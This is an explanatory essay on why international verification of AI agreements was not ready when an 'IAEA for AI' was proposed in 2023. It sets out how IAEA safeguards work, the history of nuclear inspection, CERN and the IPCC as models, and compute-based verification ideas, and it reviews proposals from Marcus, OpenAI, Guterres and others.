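# Calls for an IAEA for AI, and why international verification was not ready in 2023

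## What the IAEA, CERN and the IPCC do, and what verification requires

In 2023 the heads of several AI companies, the Secretary-General of the United Nations and some researchers called for an international body to deal with the risks of AI. Many of them compared it to an existing institution. Some named the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear facilities. Others named CERN, the European laboratory for particle physics, or the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which assesses climate science for governments. Of the three, only the IAEA checks whether states keep their agreements.

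Verification means gathering evidence that lets one party to an agreement judge whether another is keeping it. The party being checked is called the prover, and the party checking is the verifier. A government that cannot verify must rely on trust or its own spies, and few governments will give up something valuable on that basis. When the calls were made in 2023, there were no tested methods for verifying an agreement about AI, no inspection procedures and no negotiated treaty text. The nuclear system had all three, but governments had taken about half a century to build it.

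### How IAEA safeguards work

The IAEA's "safeguards" are a system of declarations, accounting, seals, cameras and inspections for nuclear material, mainly uranium and plutonium. Most states accept them through a comprehensive safeguards agreement. Liou explains in *Legally bound* that such an agreement requires a state to declare all nuclear material in all its peaceful activities, and the IAEA to verify that none of it goes into weapons.

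Nuclear verification starts with the state, which keeps accounts of its nuclear material, reports them to the IAEA in Vienna, and gives the agency the design of each facility: the layout, the form and quantity of the material inside, and the route the material takes through the plant. For a new facility, the state must provide this information before any nuclear material arrives, so that the agency can decide in advance where to measure.

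Inspectors then compare the declaration with the plant. The IAEA's *Verification and other safeguards activities* likens this to a bank audit. Inspectors check the plant's records against the state's report, then confirm that the material is there by counting and weighing items, using radiation detectors and sending small samples to IAEA laboratories. The methods overlap because a state could cheat in several ways. The IAEA's safeguards glossary lists some of them, such as falsifying shipping records, borrowing material from another plant during an inspection, or replacing real fuel assemblies with dummies, which a count would miss but a radiation detector can identify.

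The IAEA cannot keep inspectors in every plant all year, so they leave equipment behind. A seal on a container shows whether anyone has opened it, though it cannot stop them. Cameras and detectors record movements in important rooms, and almost 300 systems run unattended, some of them sending data straight to Vienna. If the seal is intact and the cameras show nothing unusual, the measurement from the last visit still holds and inspectors need not repeat all of it. The IAEA calls this "continuity of knowledge". It says its inspectors verified about 27,900 seals in 2021.

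When the IAEA finds an inconsistency, it can add further checks to its plan for that state or ask for explanations. In serious cases, it can demand a special inspection if it judges the state's information inadequate. Arms control specialists use a broader term, challenge inspection, for a short-notice inspection of a site suspected of a violation. The IAEA's *Safeguards explained* describes an annual cycle that ends with a formal conclusion about each state. The agency cannot force its way into a site, but if its board finds a state in breach, the board can report the state to the UN Security Council.

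Verification requires a measure of how much missing material matters. The IAEA uses the significant quantity, which is the approximate amount of nuclear material for which the possibility of making a nuclear explosive device cannot be ruled out. This is 8 kg for plutonium and, for highly enriched uranium, 25 kg of the uranium-235 it contains. Uranium-235 is the isotope that sustains a chain reaction, and it makes up about 0.7 per cent of natural uranium and at least 20 per cent of highly enriched uranium. The figures allow for the material a bomb-maker would lose in processing, so they are not the same as critical masses.

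The IAEA also estimates how long a state would need to turn each kind of material into finished metal weapon components. The estimate is 7 to 10 days for plutonium or highly enriched uranium metal, one to three months for material still inside used reactor fuel, and three to twelve months for uranium enriched to below 20 per cent. Under the agency's standard criteria, these times determine how quickly it must be able to detect a diversion, and so how often inspectors must visit. Together, the amount and the deadline turn the vague duty not to divert material to weapons into a task that a few hundred people can plan and carry out.

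The amounts are disputed. In a paper published by the Nonproliferation Policy Education Center, analysts from the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group, wrote that the values for plutonium and highly enriched uranium had no valid technical basis and should fall by a factor of about eight, which would put plutonium at 1 kg. But both sides agree on how to measure the material, and a kilogram of plutonium is the same in every country. They disagree only about where to set the threshold.

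Verification depends on access to nuclear sites, as the case of Iran shows. Inspectors could no longer enter Iran's main sites after Israel and the United States attacked the sites in June 2025. According to RTTNews' *IAEA Calls For Iran Nuclear Inspections* (2026), Rafael Grossi, the agency's Director General, told the Security Council more than a year later that the IAEA still could not confirm that Iran had diverted none of its material, and that satellites could not replace inspectors on the ground. Iran had declared 440 kg of highly enriched uranium, a figure the agency knows because its accounting worked until the inspectors left. If all of it is at 60 per cent, the stock contains about 264 kg of uranium-235, or more than ten significant quantities.

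The IAEA's safeguards system is large, and its work in an ordinary year is fairly routine. In 2024 the agency applied safeguards in 190 states and carried out more than 3,000 verification activities at over 1,300 facilities and other locations. A core group of about 275 inspectors does most of the travelling.

### Fifty years of construction

The first plan for controlling atomic energy relied on ownership more than on inspection. In March 1946 a committee under Dean Acheson, then US Under Secretary of State, endorsed an international Atomic Development Authority with a worldwide monopoly over most of the atomic industry. If the Authority itself held the dangerous plants and materials, inspectors would have much less to check in each state. Bernard Baruch, the financier President Truman had chosen as negotiator, added penalties that no member of the Security Council could veto, and presented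 the plan at the United Nations on 14 June 1946.

The Baruch Plan failed because the United States and the Soviet Union disagreed about whether controls or disarmament should come first. The United States would not give up its bombs until controls were working, while the Soviet Union wanted the weapons banned before controls began and refused to give up its veto. Neither government compromised, and the Department of Energy's *Negotiating International Control* describes the plan as "a dead letter by early 1947".

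The IAEA grew from a more modest idea, which President Eisenhower put to the UN General Assembly in December 1953. The IAEA's *History* says the agency was founded on 29 July 1957 to spread peaceful nuclear technology and to ensure that its help was not used for military purposes. Safeguards developed slowly. According to the Arms Control Association, an American research and advocacy group, the agency concluded its first safeguards agreement in 1959, with Canada, and its board approved a first set of principles in 1961. These early agreements covered only particular items, often a reactor or a shipment of fuel that one country had supplied to another, and not a country's whole nuclear industry.

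The Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force since 5 March 1970, obliges every member without nuclear weapons to accept IAEA safeguards on all nuclear material in its peaceful activities. It does not require this of the five members it recognises as nuclear-weapon states (the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China), which have the largest arsenals. They offer the IAEA a list of facilities, and it may choose which ones to inspect.

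A committee of the IAEA's member states then took 82 sessions to write down what inspectors could do. Industrial countries without nuclear weapons, including West Germany and Japan, feared that inspections would expose trade secrets and put their nuclear companies at a disadvantage. Ungerer (1971), West Germany's representative in Vienna, listed in *Safeguards* what his government had obtained: inspectors would normally go only to "strategic points" that the state and the agency had defined together, the text capped the inspection effort, the agency would receive the minimum of information, and a state could object to an individual inspector. In the same collection, Ryukichi Imai of the Japan Atomic Power Company wrote that the task was to "detect and thereby deter" and had nothing to do with international spying. The IAEA's board approved the text in 1971, and Finland brought the first comprehensive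 agreement into force in 1972.

States agreed to inspections only with those limits, which was probably a fair compromise. But the limits led inspectors to focus on the places that states had told them about.

### What Iraq hid

Iraq had joined the treaty and signed a safeguards agreement, but during the 1980s it ran a secret nuclear weapons programme. Annual inspections of its declared facilities detected virtually nothing of the programme, according to the Congressional Research Service's *States' Obligations Under Additional Protocols to IAEA Comprehensive Safeguards Agreements*. The programme came to light in 1991, after Iraq had invaded Kuwait and lost the Gulf War, when the Security Council gave IAEA teams the right to go anywhere and question anyone.

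In an extract printed in the IAEA Bulletin's *Arms Control & Verification* (1997), David Fischer, a historian of the agency, pointed out that Iraq had used "unsuspected and unwatched clandestine plants" rather than cheating the agency's accounts by diverting declared material. Fischer thought that without the war, the IAEA might have learned of the programme only when Iraq showed the world a bomb.

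The case shows that checking declared facilities, which a state has reported to inspectors, is a different task from searching for hidden ones, which it has not reported. Inspectors can finish checking a list of declared facilities, but a search for hidden ones has no natural end because it covers the whole country. The IAEA distinguishes between the correctness of a declaration, meaning that what it contains is true, and its completeness, meaning that it leaves nothing out. A declaration can be entirely correct and still omit the plant that inspectors most need to find.

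More inspectors alone would not have solved this. Hans Blix, then the IAEA's Director General, said that the agency could not scour the territory of its many member states "in a blind search". It needed satellite images, trade records and tips from national intelligence services to know where to look. Some governments objected that they had agreed to let the IAEA verify their declarations, not to "fishing expeditions".

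The next test came almost at once, in North Korea. In 1992 the IAEA's laboratory analysis of North Korean samples did not match the country's account of its plutonium, and the agency concluded that North Korea had understated how much it had separated. Satellite images also suggested that it had undeclared waste stores. The agency demanded a special inspection, but North Korea refused, so the inspectors did not get in even though detection had worked. The IAEA's board reported North Korea to the Security Council, and the matter passed to diplomats.

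Verification went better in South Africa. In 1993 the country announced that it had built nuclear weapons and dismantled them before joining the treaty. It opened its sites and operating records to the IAEA, which spent months reconstructing the history of the programme. Even then, the agency concluded only that it had found no indication that South Africa's declaration was incomplete. Inspectors can seldom establish more than this about whether a declaration is complete, and the value of that finding depends on how thoroughly they were able to search.

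In May 1997 the IAEA's board approved the Model Additional Protocol, which states may add to their safeguards agreements. The IAEA's *Additional Protocol* explains why it was needed. Safeguards had worked well on declared material, but the agency "was not well-equipped" to detect undeclared material. Under the protocol a state reports on its whole fuel cycle, from mines to waste, along with related research and manufacturing. Inspectors may enter any building on a nuclear site, with as little as two hours' notice if they are already there for an inspection and usually 24 hours otherwise. They may also take environmental samples, such as swabs of dust, in places that the state never declared as nuclear. These samples are useful because nuclear work leaves traces of material that can show what a plant has been doing.

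The protocol is voluntary. By March 2023, shortly before most of the calls for an "IAEA for AI", it was in force in 141 states. That was 26 years after the board approved it and 77 years after Baruch's speech.

### CERN and the IPCC

CERN is a research laboratory near Geneva. Twelve European states founded it in 1954, and its members, now about two dozen, fund it roughly in proportion to their national incomes. They share machines that few of them could build alone, above all the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator in a 27-kilometre ring under the border between Switzerland and France. Physicists from universities around the world run experiments there and take the data home. CERN's founding convention rules out work for military requirements and calls for open publication of results, but it applies only to CERN's own laboratory. A country that builds its own accelerator does not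 have to declare it to CERN, and CERN has no inspectors.

The World Meteorological Organization and the UN Environment Programme set up the IPCC in 1988 to tell governments what scientists know about climate change. It has no laboratory. Every five to seven years, several hundred researchers, whom the panel does not pay, assess the published literature. Other experts and governments comment on the drafts, and then delegates from the member governments go through the summary for policymakers line by line until they all accept it. This process is slow, but it makes it hard for a government to dismiss the summary later as someone else's opinion. The IPCC does not make policy. It writes methods for countries to estimate their own emissions, but does not check whether they apply them honestly.

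### Compute, chips and training runs

Most proposals to verify agreements about AI start from compute, the amount of calculation used to train or run an AI model. It is measured in FLOPs, each of which is one arithmetic operation on decimal numbers. Training builds a model by adjusting its parameters, the numbers that determine its answers, until it does well on a very large body of data. Inference means running the finished model to answer requests.

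Researchers estimate the compute of a training run for a language model with a rule of thumb:

C ≈ 6 × N × D

Here N is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training data. The factor of 6 comes from roughly two operations per parameter to process each token and four more to work out how to adjust the parameters. GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, had 175 billion parameters and trained on about 300 billion tokens, which gives roughly 3 × 10²³ FLOP. Estimates from outside OpenAI for GPT-4, released in March 2023, are around 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, about sixty times as much.

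Totals of this size require AI chips, processors specialised for training and running AI models. The standard example from 2023 is Nvidia's H100, which can perform just under 10¹⁵ operations per second in the number format common in training. In practice, a training run might achieve 40 per cent of that. At that rate, one H100 would need about 1,600 years to perform 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, and ten thousand would need about two months. Companies own many kinds of chip, so analysts often convert a stock into H100-equivalents, the number of H100s with the same computing power.

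The chips also have to work closely together. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory. Training a model the size of GPT-3 by the usual method takes about 16 bytes per parameter, or 2,800 gigabytes, so the model has to be spread over at least 35 chips, excluding memory for the data passing through it. Thousands more chips work on different portions of the training data, and all of them must combine their results after every step, many thousands of times in a run. This favours putting the chips in one data centre, or a few, with very fast links between them. Both the chips and the data centres are physical objects that someone can count. Ten thousand H100s draw about 7 megawatts at full load, as much as several thousand American homes, excluding cooling and other equipment.

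Hence the idea of a compute threshold, a quantity of compute above which a rule applies to a training run or a facility. The European Union's AI Act, for instance, presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk once its training has taken more than 10²⁵ FLOP. A threshold of this kind resembles the significant quantity in that it gives an inspector a number to check against. (Whether it marks anything as definite as the material for a bomb is a matter of dispute.)

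A verifier who knows how many chips a site has, how fast they are and how long they have been running can work out the most compute the site could have delivered, but cannot tell from this what the chips were used for. The same H100s can train a new model, answer customers' requests or simulate the weather, and their owner can switch them between jobs by loading different software.

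## International AI bodies and verification research before 2023

People had been proposing international bodies for AI since at least 2017, but most wrote little about how anyone would check what states were doing. Researchers who studied verification focused mostly on weapons or on companies' promises to the public, and paid hardly any attention to training runs in a rival country.

### Proposals for international bodies

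In July 2017 the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus called for an AI counterpart to CERN in a New York Times article. He thought AI research was stuck because systems could find patterns in data but had little grasp of how the world works. He doubted that existing laboratories would fix this. He thought university labs were too small for a problem with as many parts as machine reading, and corporate labs had the money but tended to spend it on narrow problems such as placing advertisements. OpenAI had only about 50 staff, while CERN had thousands of scientists and billions of dollars. Marcus proposed an international mission to teach machines to read, which would make AI a public good. He did not discuss compliance, and did not need to, because his laboratory would not have limited anyone else's work.

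France and Canada proposed an international AI body modeled on the IPCC. The Government of Canada's *Canada-France Statement on Artificial Intelligence* (2018) called for an international study group that could become "a global point of reference" for research results and best practices. That December, the office of the Prime Minister of Canada published a proposed mandate for the group, which it called the International Panel on Artificial Intelligence. The Government of Canada's *International Panel on Artificial Intelligence* (2019) set out a draft structure with working groups, an independent secretariat, and a steering committee of states, companies, scientists and civil society. Participating countries would commit to "consider and advance" the panel's conclusions, which is a much lighter duty than opening a site to inspectors.

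France and Canada planned to launch the panel at the G7 summit in Biarritz in August 2019, according to Global Government Forum's *French and Canadians to launch global panel on ethical AI*. It started work only in June 2020, with a new name, the Global Partnership on AI, and a different job. According to Science|Business' *Global artificial intelligence research council launches*, it aimed to "bridge the gap between theory and practice on AI policy". Its experts worked on practical projects in areas such as responsible AI and the future of work. Unlike the IPCC's members, the partnership's governments did not approve its reports line by line, so the reports did not commit them even to a shared account of the evidence. The 15 founding members included the United States and the European Union but not China, so the partnership would have been a poor place to negotiate limits between rivals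 even if its members had wanted to.

Erdélyi and Goldsmith, a lawyer and a computer scientist, came closer to the problem of compliance when they proposed an International Artificial Intelligence Organization in 2018. In a revised version of the proposal, *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2020), they compared a formal body with binding rules to an informal one with voluntary rules. They expected violations to be hard to detect, because keeping up with the technology would take expertise that weaker countries lack. They also thought countries would have strong incentives to cheat, so in the long run powerful oversight and enforcement would "probably be indispensable". Both points favour a formal body. But they doubted that states would hand over authority on matters of national security, or share much information, before anyone had agreed on what to regulate.

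Erdélyi and Goldsmith recommended starting informally, in a neutral country, with non-binding guidelines and standards. Enforcement could come later. Their plan was probably realistic about what governments would accept, but it put off deciding what an inspector would examine.

Zaidi and Dafoe (2021), in *International Control of Powerful Technology*, studied the Baruch Plan and the proposals that led up to it. They concluded that a drastic scheme can become official policy when a technology is frightening enough, but that its support may be shallow and partly cynical. Their account also shows why the order of disclosure matters. Baruch wanted to start with a survey of Soviet resources. If the United States had then abandoned the process halfway through, it would have lost little, while the Soviet Union would already have given away secret information. An AI agreement could presumably fail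 for the same reason if one side had to reveal its data centres first.

Zaidi and Dafoe acknowledged limits to the comparison. They pointed out that private companies develop most AI, and that countries can observe each other's nuclear tests and missile deployments without permission more easily than AI development. They also argued that nuclear weapons add little strategic value once a country can be sure of striking back after an attack, but they saw no such plateau for AI. If they are right, a country that is already well ahead would still gain by cheating. They studied only one historical episode, however, and did not propose a way to verify an AI agreement.

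Little academic work addressed international institutions for AI. In May 2023, *The Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, a research agenda for political scientists, still described their field as more concerned with applications of AI than with the emerging system of global regulation.

### Autonomous weapons and the problem of software

Since 2014, members of the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts arms such as blinding lasers, have discussed whether to ban or limit lethal autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without a human decision. Brundage, Avin and colleagues noted in *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (2020) that several great powers repeatedly argued that if they did not build such weapons, others would. A treaty could answer that argument only if its members could check that the others were complying.

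Verification was hard to arrange, because a drone that waits for a human order to fire and a drone that does not may be the same aircraft with different software. Sceptics of a ban raised this point throughout the talks. In 2019 the treaty's members agreed on eleven guiding principles, none of which provides for inspections.

Mittelsteadt's *AI Verification* (2021), a report for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University, was one of the few detailed attempts to answer the objection. He began with the reasons these weapons are difficult to inspect. Much of their software is produced by training rather than written by a programmer, so even good engineers may be unable to read it. Onlookers cannot see it running, so they cannot tell whether a person or a program is in control. Governments keep the software secret and can change it as soon as inspectors leave.

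Many experts had assumed that inspectors would need to see all of a weapon's software, since any part they did not see could hide the forbidden program. Mittelsteadt proposed showing them only the relevant parts. For a drone that must not fire without a human decision, the owner would show inspectors the system that releases the weapons and could keep the rest sealed, including the operating system. The inspectors would assume that the sealed parts contain AI, and would trace where an order to fire can come from. They could certify the drone only if every possible order comes from parts they have examined and leads back to a human operator. The owner could prevent the sealed parts from firing the weapons by leaving out the wiring between them, or by passing every order through a short piece of code that inspectors could read in full.

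Inspectors could detect later changes to the code by keeping a cryptographic hash of it, a short string of characters calculated from the code. Even a small change to the code produces a very different hash, and nobody can feasibly work back from the hash to the code, so inspectors could compare hashes on their next visit without holding any secrets. They would still have to make sure that the drone flew with the code they had hashed.

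Mittelsteadt also suggested fitting the drone with a sensor, still hypothetical, for the electromagnetic radiation that its electronics emit. This radiation is a side channel, a physical trace of computation from which an observer can infer the workload, or what the chips are running. The sensor would learn the drone's normal pattern and alert inspectors to anything unfamiliar. Researchers funded by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, had used the same idea to detect malicious software more than 99 per cent of the time. But they were not looking for changes in who controls a weapon, and Mittelsteadt acknowledged that power lines, radar jamming and ageing circuits could alter the signal.

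Mittelsteadt's simplest method was to open the machine and look for AI chips. This would work best on large, expensive systems that need fast reactions. A small drone might use an ordinary processor, which can also run AI programs, though often more slowly. Mittelsteadt called his report "a list of possibilities, not answers", and he expected that many weapons would need redesigning before anyone could inspect them with these methods.

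Governments might not welcome even a workable inspection. *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence* (Lamberth and Scharre, 2023) quotes the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, who argue that the transparency needed to prove compliance can also expose weaknesses for a rival to exploit. A government that let a rival study the software controlling its weapons might reveal how to disable them.

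### Why large quantities of chips are easier to check

A rule about a weapon's software governs something that nobody can see from the outside and that is very easy to copy. Someone with one forbidden program can install it on a thousand drones, so inspectors who miss a single file may have missed the whole violation.

A country that hides one chip gains only that chip's compute. A hundred undeclared H100s would take about 16 years to complete a training run the size of GPT-4's. Inspectors can therefore tolerate small errors in their count, much as the IAEA plans its work around significant quantities rather than every gram of plutonium.

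A large training run is also easier to inspect than a drone's software because it lasts for weeks or months, so inspectors could arrive in the middle of it. A drone's owner might switch the software in seconds, before or after a visit. Inspectors could also count the chips without reading any code, which would make the visit easier for the chips' owner to accept.

These advantages are greatest for a limit on how many chips a country may operate. A ban on training above a compute threshold is harder to check because inspectors would also have to find out what the chips had been used for, so part of the software problem remains.

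### Verifiable claims about compute

Brundage and colleagues made some early suggestions about verification in 2020. Their report had 59 authors, from AI companies, universities and think tanks, and dealt mainly with trust in AI developers. Companies were publishing ethical principles, but outsiders could not check whether they followed them. The report urged developers to make "verifiable claims" instead, which it defined as falsifiable statements whose likelihood people can judge from evidence and arguments. Most of its ten recommendations covered topics such as outside audits and rewards for finding flaws, but two dealt directly with checking how companies use compute.

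One recommendation was that at least one AI company should measure the compute used in a single project in great detail. Auditors who compared a company's total computing power with its reported use might find an unreported project, much as the IAEA audits nuclear plants. However, the AI industry had no common standard for these records. Chips calculate in several number formats, so one operation is not always equivalent to another, and a project may build on an already trained model. The paper did not recommend making comprehensive reporting compulsory, and it left open who should see the results.

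They also asked industry and academia to develop security features for AI chips. Many ordinary processors already had a secure enclave, an isolated area where a program can run without interference even if an intruder controls the rest of the machine. Some computers could also perform remote attestation, in which a computer uses a secret key to sign a statement about itself, such as which software it is running, so that someone elsewhere can check it. Researchers now use the term "hardware-enabled mechanism" for a feature built into or fitted around a chip that records, proves or limits what the chip does.

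In one experiment that Brundage and colleagues cite, researchers trained a small image-recognition model inside an enclave on an ordinary processor. Each pass through the data took 12.9 minutes instead of 12.3, and the model's final accuracy was 90.8 per cent instead of 92.4. These losses were modest, but the largest models needed specialised AI chips, and nobody yet offered enclaves for those. Researchers had also broken some existing enclaves. Under a treaty, the suspected cheat could be a government that owns the chip and can take it apart in a laboratory, which is harder to guard against than a thief trying to steal a company's data.

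The report's appendix on arms control is its most direct link to later plans for AI treaties. Brundage and colleagues observed that a chip can perform only a known number of operations per second and that chips are "countable, trackable, and inspectable", whereas people can copy code and models at almost no cost. They called hardware "uniquely governable, at least in principle", but described the discussion as exploratory and said it was unclear how feasible checks on hardware would be. Their example was a bottleneck in the manufacture of autonomous weapons rather than a limit on training runs.

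In *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (April 2023), Baker found no earlier research that had looked closely at verification when comparing AI with nuclear weapons. He focused on training with thousands of specialised chips, which he considered relatively tractable, and argued that preparation could reduce the difficulties to a level that nuclear arms control had managed. States would need, but did not yet have, affordable and secure ways to check chips without exposing private data, and an initial verification system, even an incomplete one, that they could expand quickly when they had the political will.

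If the United States and China had agreed in 2022 to ban training runs above 10²⁶ FLOP, inspectors could have calculated the maximum compute of a declared data centre by counting its chips. But nobody had worked out which records inspectors should demand, how to confirm that the records matched what the chips had done, or how to do this without seeing the other country's models and data. Nor had anyone produced a procedure for these checks that both governments would accept.

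## What company leaders, governments and the UN called for in 2023

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and within two months it had about 100 million users. Calls for an international body began in April 2023, first from an investor and two researchers, then from company leaders, the UN Secretary-General and the British government.

### April: a secure facility and a neutral agency

In mid-April Ian Hogarth, a British technology investor who owned shares in the AI company Anthropic, published an essay in the Financial Times about "God-like AI", his name for a system that could learn and develop without supervision and might escape human control. He proposed requiring anyone trying to build one to work in a highly secure facility cut off from outside networks. All other attempts would be illegal, and developers could sell a system only once they had proved it safe. His precedent was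 CERN, an intergovernmental organisation that runs research without a profit motive. He also urged governments to regulate access to the newest AI chips during 2023, because he expected models trained in 2024 to use up to 100 times as much compute as the largest existing ones.

Hogarth's facility would have needed a worldwide monopoly, which makes it closer to the Atomic Development Authority proposed in 1946 than to CERN. His plan would have failed unless governments could find anyone training large models elsewhere. He did not explain how they would do this, although control over chip sales would have limited who could train such models.

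On 18 April, Gary Marcus and Anka Reuel, a doctoral student in computer science at Stanford, published *The world needs an international agency for artificial intelligence* in The Economist. The article began with dangers ranging from cybercrime and election misinformation to new toxins and, more speculatively, a risk to humanity itself. Marcus had proposed a CERN for AI in 2017, but he and Reuel now called for a "global, neutral, non-profit" agency with support from governments, business and society. They wanted it quickly because, they argued, early choices about a technology tend to get locked in.

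Marcus and Reuel's precedents included the IAEA and the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the UN agency that advises states on air travel, which the technology news site The Decoder describes as a milder example. They left open which kind of agency AI should have. An agency like the IAEA would need inspectors and a right to enter sites, while one that mainly gave advice might need neither.

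### The Senate hearing of 16 May

A month later Marcus testified before a US Senate subcommittee beside Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI. Marcus later wrote that Altman told him just before the hearing that he supported an international agency. Marcus replied that Altman should tell the Senate so, and was amazed when he did.

In *Testimony before the U.S. Senate*, Altman (2023) mainly asked the US government to consider licensing or registration for models above "a crucial threshold of capabilities", with testing before release. His international request came last and was much vaguer. He said policymakers should examine "potential intergovernmental oversight mechanisms". The Christian Science Monitor's *ChatGPT CEO to Congress* (2023) reported that he proposed a US or global agency that could grant and revoke licences for the most powerful systems.

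Senator Dick Durbin asked how any authority could deal with AI from outside the United States. According to Tech Policy Press' *Transcript* of the hearing, Marcus answered that the diplomacy was "over my pay grade". Altman then conceded that a global body sounds naive but said there was precedent: "We've done it before with the IAEA." He thought it could work because of the chip supply chain, the limited number of competitive AI chips and the power the United States had over the companies.

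These are reasons to think other countries could be made to join. The United States could withhold chips from a government that refused the rules, but it would still need to know whether a government that accepted them was following them. Other countries would want to know the same about the United States, and they had no similar control over its chip supply.

Senator Lindsey Graham told Altman that a world organisation would never get this right without dealing with China. Altman answered that a world organisation was not necessarily needed, as long as some standards or controls had global effect. He did not say how anyone would apply them to China.

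The senators also heard about the other two models, CERN and the IPCC. Marcus said the world might ultimately need something like CERN, but for AI safety. Durbin tentatively called CERN an international arbiter of nuclear research, which suggests how easily people confused these institutions. Senator Chris Coons pointed instead to the IPCC, which he credited with giving governments a common understanding of climate change even when they disagreed about what to do. The companies disagreed too, with Christina Montgomery of IBM opposing even a new American agency.

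### OpenAI's "Governance of superintelligence"

Six days after the hearing, Altman and two other OpenAI founders, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, published the most specific call any company made that year. *Governance of superintelligence* (2023) is about systems "dramatically more capable than even AGI" (artificial general intelligence, which usually means AI that can do any intellectual task a person can). The three founders thought it conceivable that within ten years AI systems would outperform experts in most fields and do as much productive work as one of the largest companies.

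They expected that the world would eventually need "something like an IAEA" for such projects. Any effort above a threshold of capability, or of resources such as compute, would come under an international authority that could inspect systems, require audits, test compliance with safety standards, limit how widely systems were deployed, and set security requirements.

OpenAI put no number on the threshold, and whether an authority bases it on compute or capability makes a large difference. Inspectors can estimate the compute of a training run before it starts, but they can measure capability only by testing a model that already exists. They need the developer's help to run those tests, and a developer who wanted to stay below the threshold could show them a weaker model.

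The powers would be hard to use for similar reasons. An audit of a company's records is of little use unless the auditor knows the records are complete. Testing for compliance requires access to the model and agreed safety standards, which did not exist in 2023. A limit on deployment is fairly easy to check when a company sells its model to the public, but much harder when an army uses one in secret.

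OpenAI's only sentence on how to check any of this said that "tracking compute and energy usage could go a long way" and gave some hope that the idea was implementable. This was a reasonable place to start, although compute and energy totals do not show what the chips were used for. OpenAI did not say who would do the tracking, how anyone would confirm the figures, or how to find a data centre that its owner had not declared.

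The IAEA makes its agreements with states, but OpenAI wrote about "efforts", which in 2023 mostly meant companies. A national regulator can close a company that refuses to admit inspectors, but a government running its own project would first have to agree to admit them, and OpenAI did not explain why a government would agree.

As a first step, companies could voluntarily adopt parts of what the agency might one day require. Individual countries could then make them compulsory. This order would have let companies try out methods of counting and reporting with little at stake. The trial would have been easier than enforcing a treaty, because a company that volunteers its figures wants people to believe them, while a government that cheats on a treaty will work hard to defeat the same methods. In July, seven companies, including OpenAI, made voluntary commitments to the White House on matters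 such as outside testing and cybersecurity, but they did not promise to report their compute or energy use.

OpenAI also wanted the leading developers to coordinate. It suggested that governments could set up a joint project for existing efforts to join, a model closer to CERN than to the IAEA. Or developers could agree to limit how fast the capability of the best systems grew each year, with the new organisation backing the agreement. Such a limit would be harder to verify than a compute threshold, because everyone would need the same measure of capability, a company could keep its best model private, and better algorithms can raise capability without more chips.

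A few paragraphs after proposing a global inspectorate, Altman, Brockman and Sutskever argued against trying to stop superintelligence altogether. They wrote that stopping it would take "something like a global surveillance regime", and that even such a regime might fail because the cost was falling every year and the number of developers was growing. The argument fits awkwardly with their proposal, but both can be right, because a ban has to catch every project while an inspectorate with a threshold has to catch only the largest, whose chips and power supply are the hardest to hide. If costs keep falling, though, smaller projects will reach the same capability, and the authority will have to lower its threshold and watch more sites each year.

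### Guterres and the member states

On 12 June, at a press briefing mainly about disinformation, UN Secretary-General António Guterres said he would favour an AI agency "inspired by" the IAEA, according to the United Nations' *Secretary-General Urges Broad Engagement from All Stakeholders*. When a reporter asked him to expand, he said that "only Member States can create it, not the Secretariat of the United Nations". As head of the Secretariat, the UN's staff, Guterres could recommend an agency, but the governments whose data centres it might inspect would have to negotiate and accept its powers.

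Guterres liked the IAEA because it was a "very solid, knowledge-based institution" that also had some regulatory functions, "even if limited". He did not mention inspections in that answer. He doubted that anyone could write lasting rules for a field that moved so quickly. He preferred codes of conduct that could change, and wanted to keep international law for a few red lines, such as a ban on autonomous weapons. This may have been the right approach to AI in general, but it fits badly with the model he had just praised, because inspectors need a fixed rule to check against.

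The British Prime Minister, Rishi Sunak, also supported the idea, according to a Reuters report from the same day, carried by Global News as *AI watchdog agency proposal gets backing from UN chief* (2023). He wanted Britain to be home to global AI safety regulation and planned to host a summit later in the year. The report doesn't mention any powers he wanted an agency to have.

On 18 July Britain convened the Security Council's first debate on AI. In *Secretary-General's remarks to the Security Council on Artificial Intelligence*, Guterres (2023) welcomed calls from some member states for a new UN body and now named three possible models: the IAEA, ICAO and the IPCC. The body would help countries benefit from AI and reduce its risks, and it would "establish and administer internationally-agreed mechanisms of monitoring and governance". He left it to member states to decide what the body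 would monitor.

Guterres also gave the clearest warning of the year from a senior official about how difficult this would be. He said that powerful models were already available to the public, that private companies led the field, and that AI tools, unlike nuclear material, could move around the world "leaving very little trace". The last point applies much more to software than to chips, which he did not discuss.

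UN Secretary-General António Guterres's first practical step was an advisory body with members from governments, companies and universities, which would report on options for governing AI by the end of the year. He launched it in October. In the speech announcing the body, he also asked states to conclude a binding treaty on autonomous weapons by 2026. He was willing to set a deadline for a treaty where he thought states knew what they wanted to prohibit, but on AI in general he asked for options.

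### From an agency to a scientific panel

By the autumn the IPCC had become the more popular comparison. In September Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, called for a similar body to advise governments on the risks and benefits of AI. In an October article in the Financial Times, Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind who then ran Inflection AI, and Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, proposed an international panel on AI safety. They argued that lawmakers did not yet understand the technology well enough to regulate it. The panel's independent experts would gather existing evidence and report regularly on what AI could do and where it was heading. Like the IPCC, the panel would not do its own basic research, and it would have no power to inspect anyone.

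Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, told the Guardian that month that he wanted to start with something like the IPCC. He said a CERN for AI safety research might come later, and perhaps one day an equivalent of the IAEA to audit what developers were doing. Other researchers wanted stronger measures immediately. Marcus pointed out that Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and dozens of others had just endorsed licensing, audits and safety reviews before release, along with international governance.

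An expert panel was easier to ask for than an agency because governments could join without opening any sites to inspection, and rivals could sit on it together. On 26 October Sunak, who had supported a body like the IAEA in June, proposed a global group of experts that would publish a report on the state of AI science. He cited the IPCC as the inspiration.

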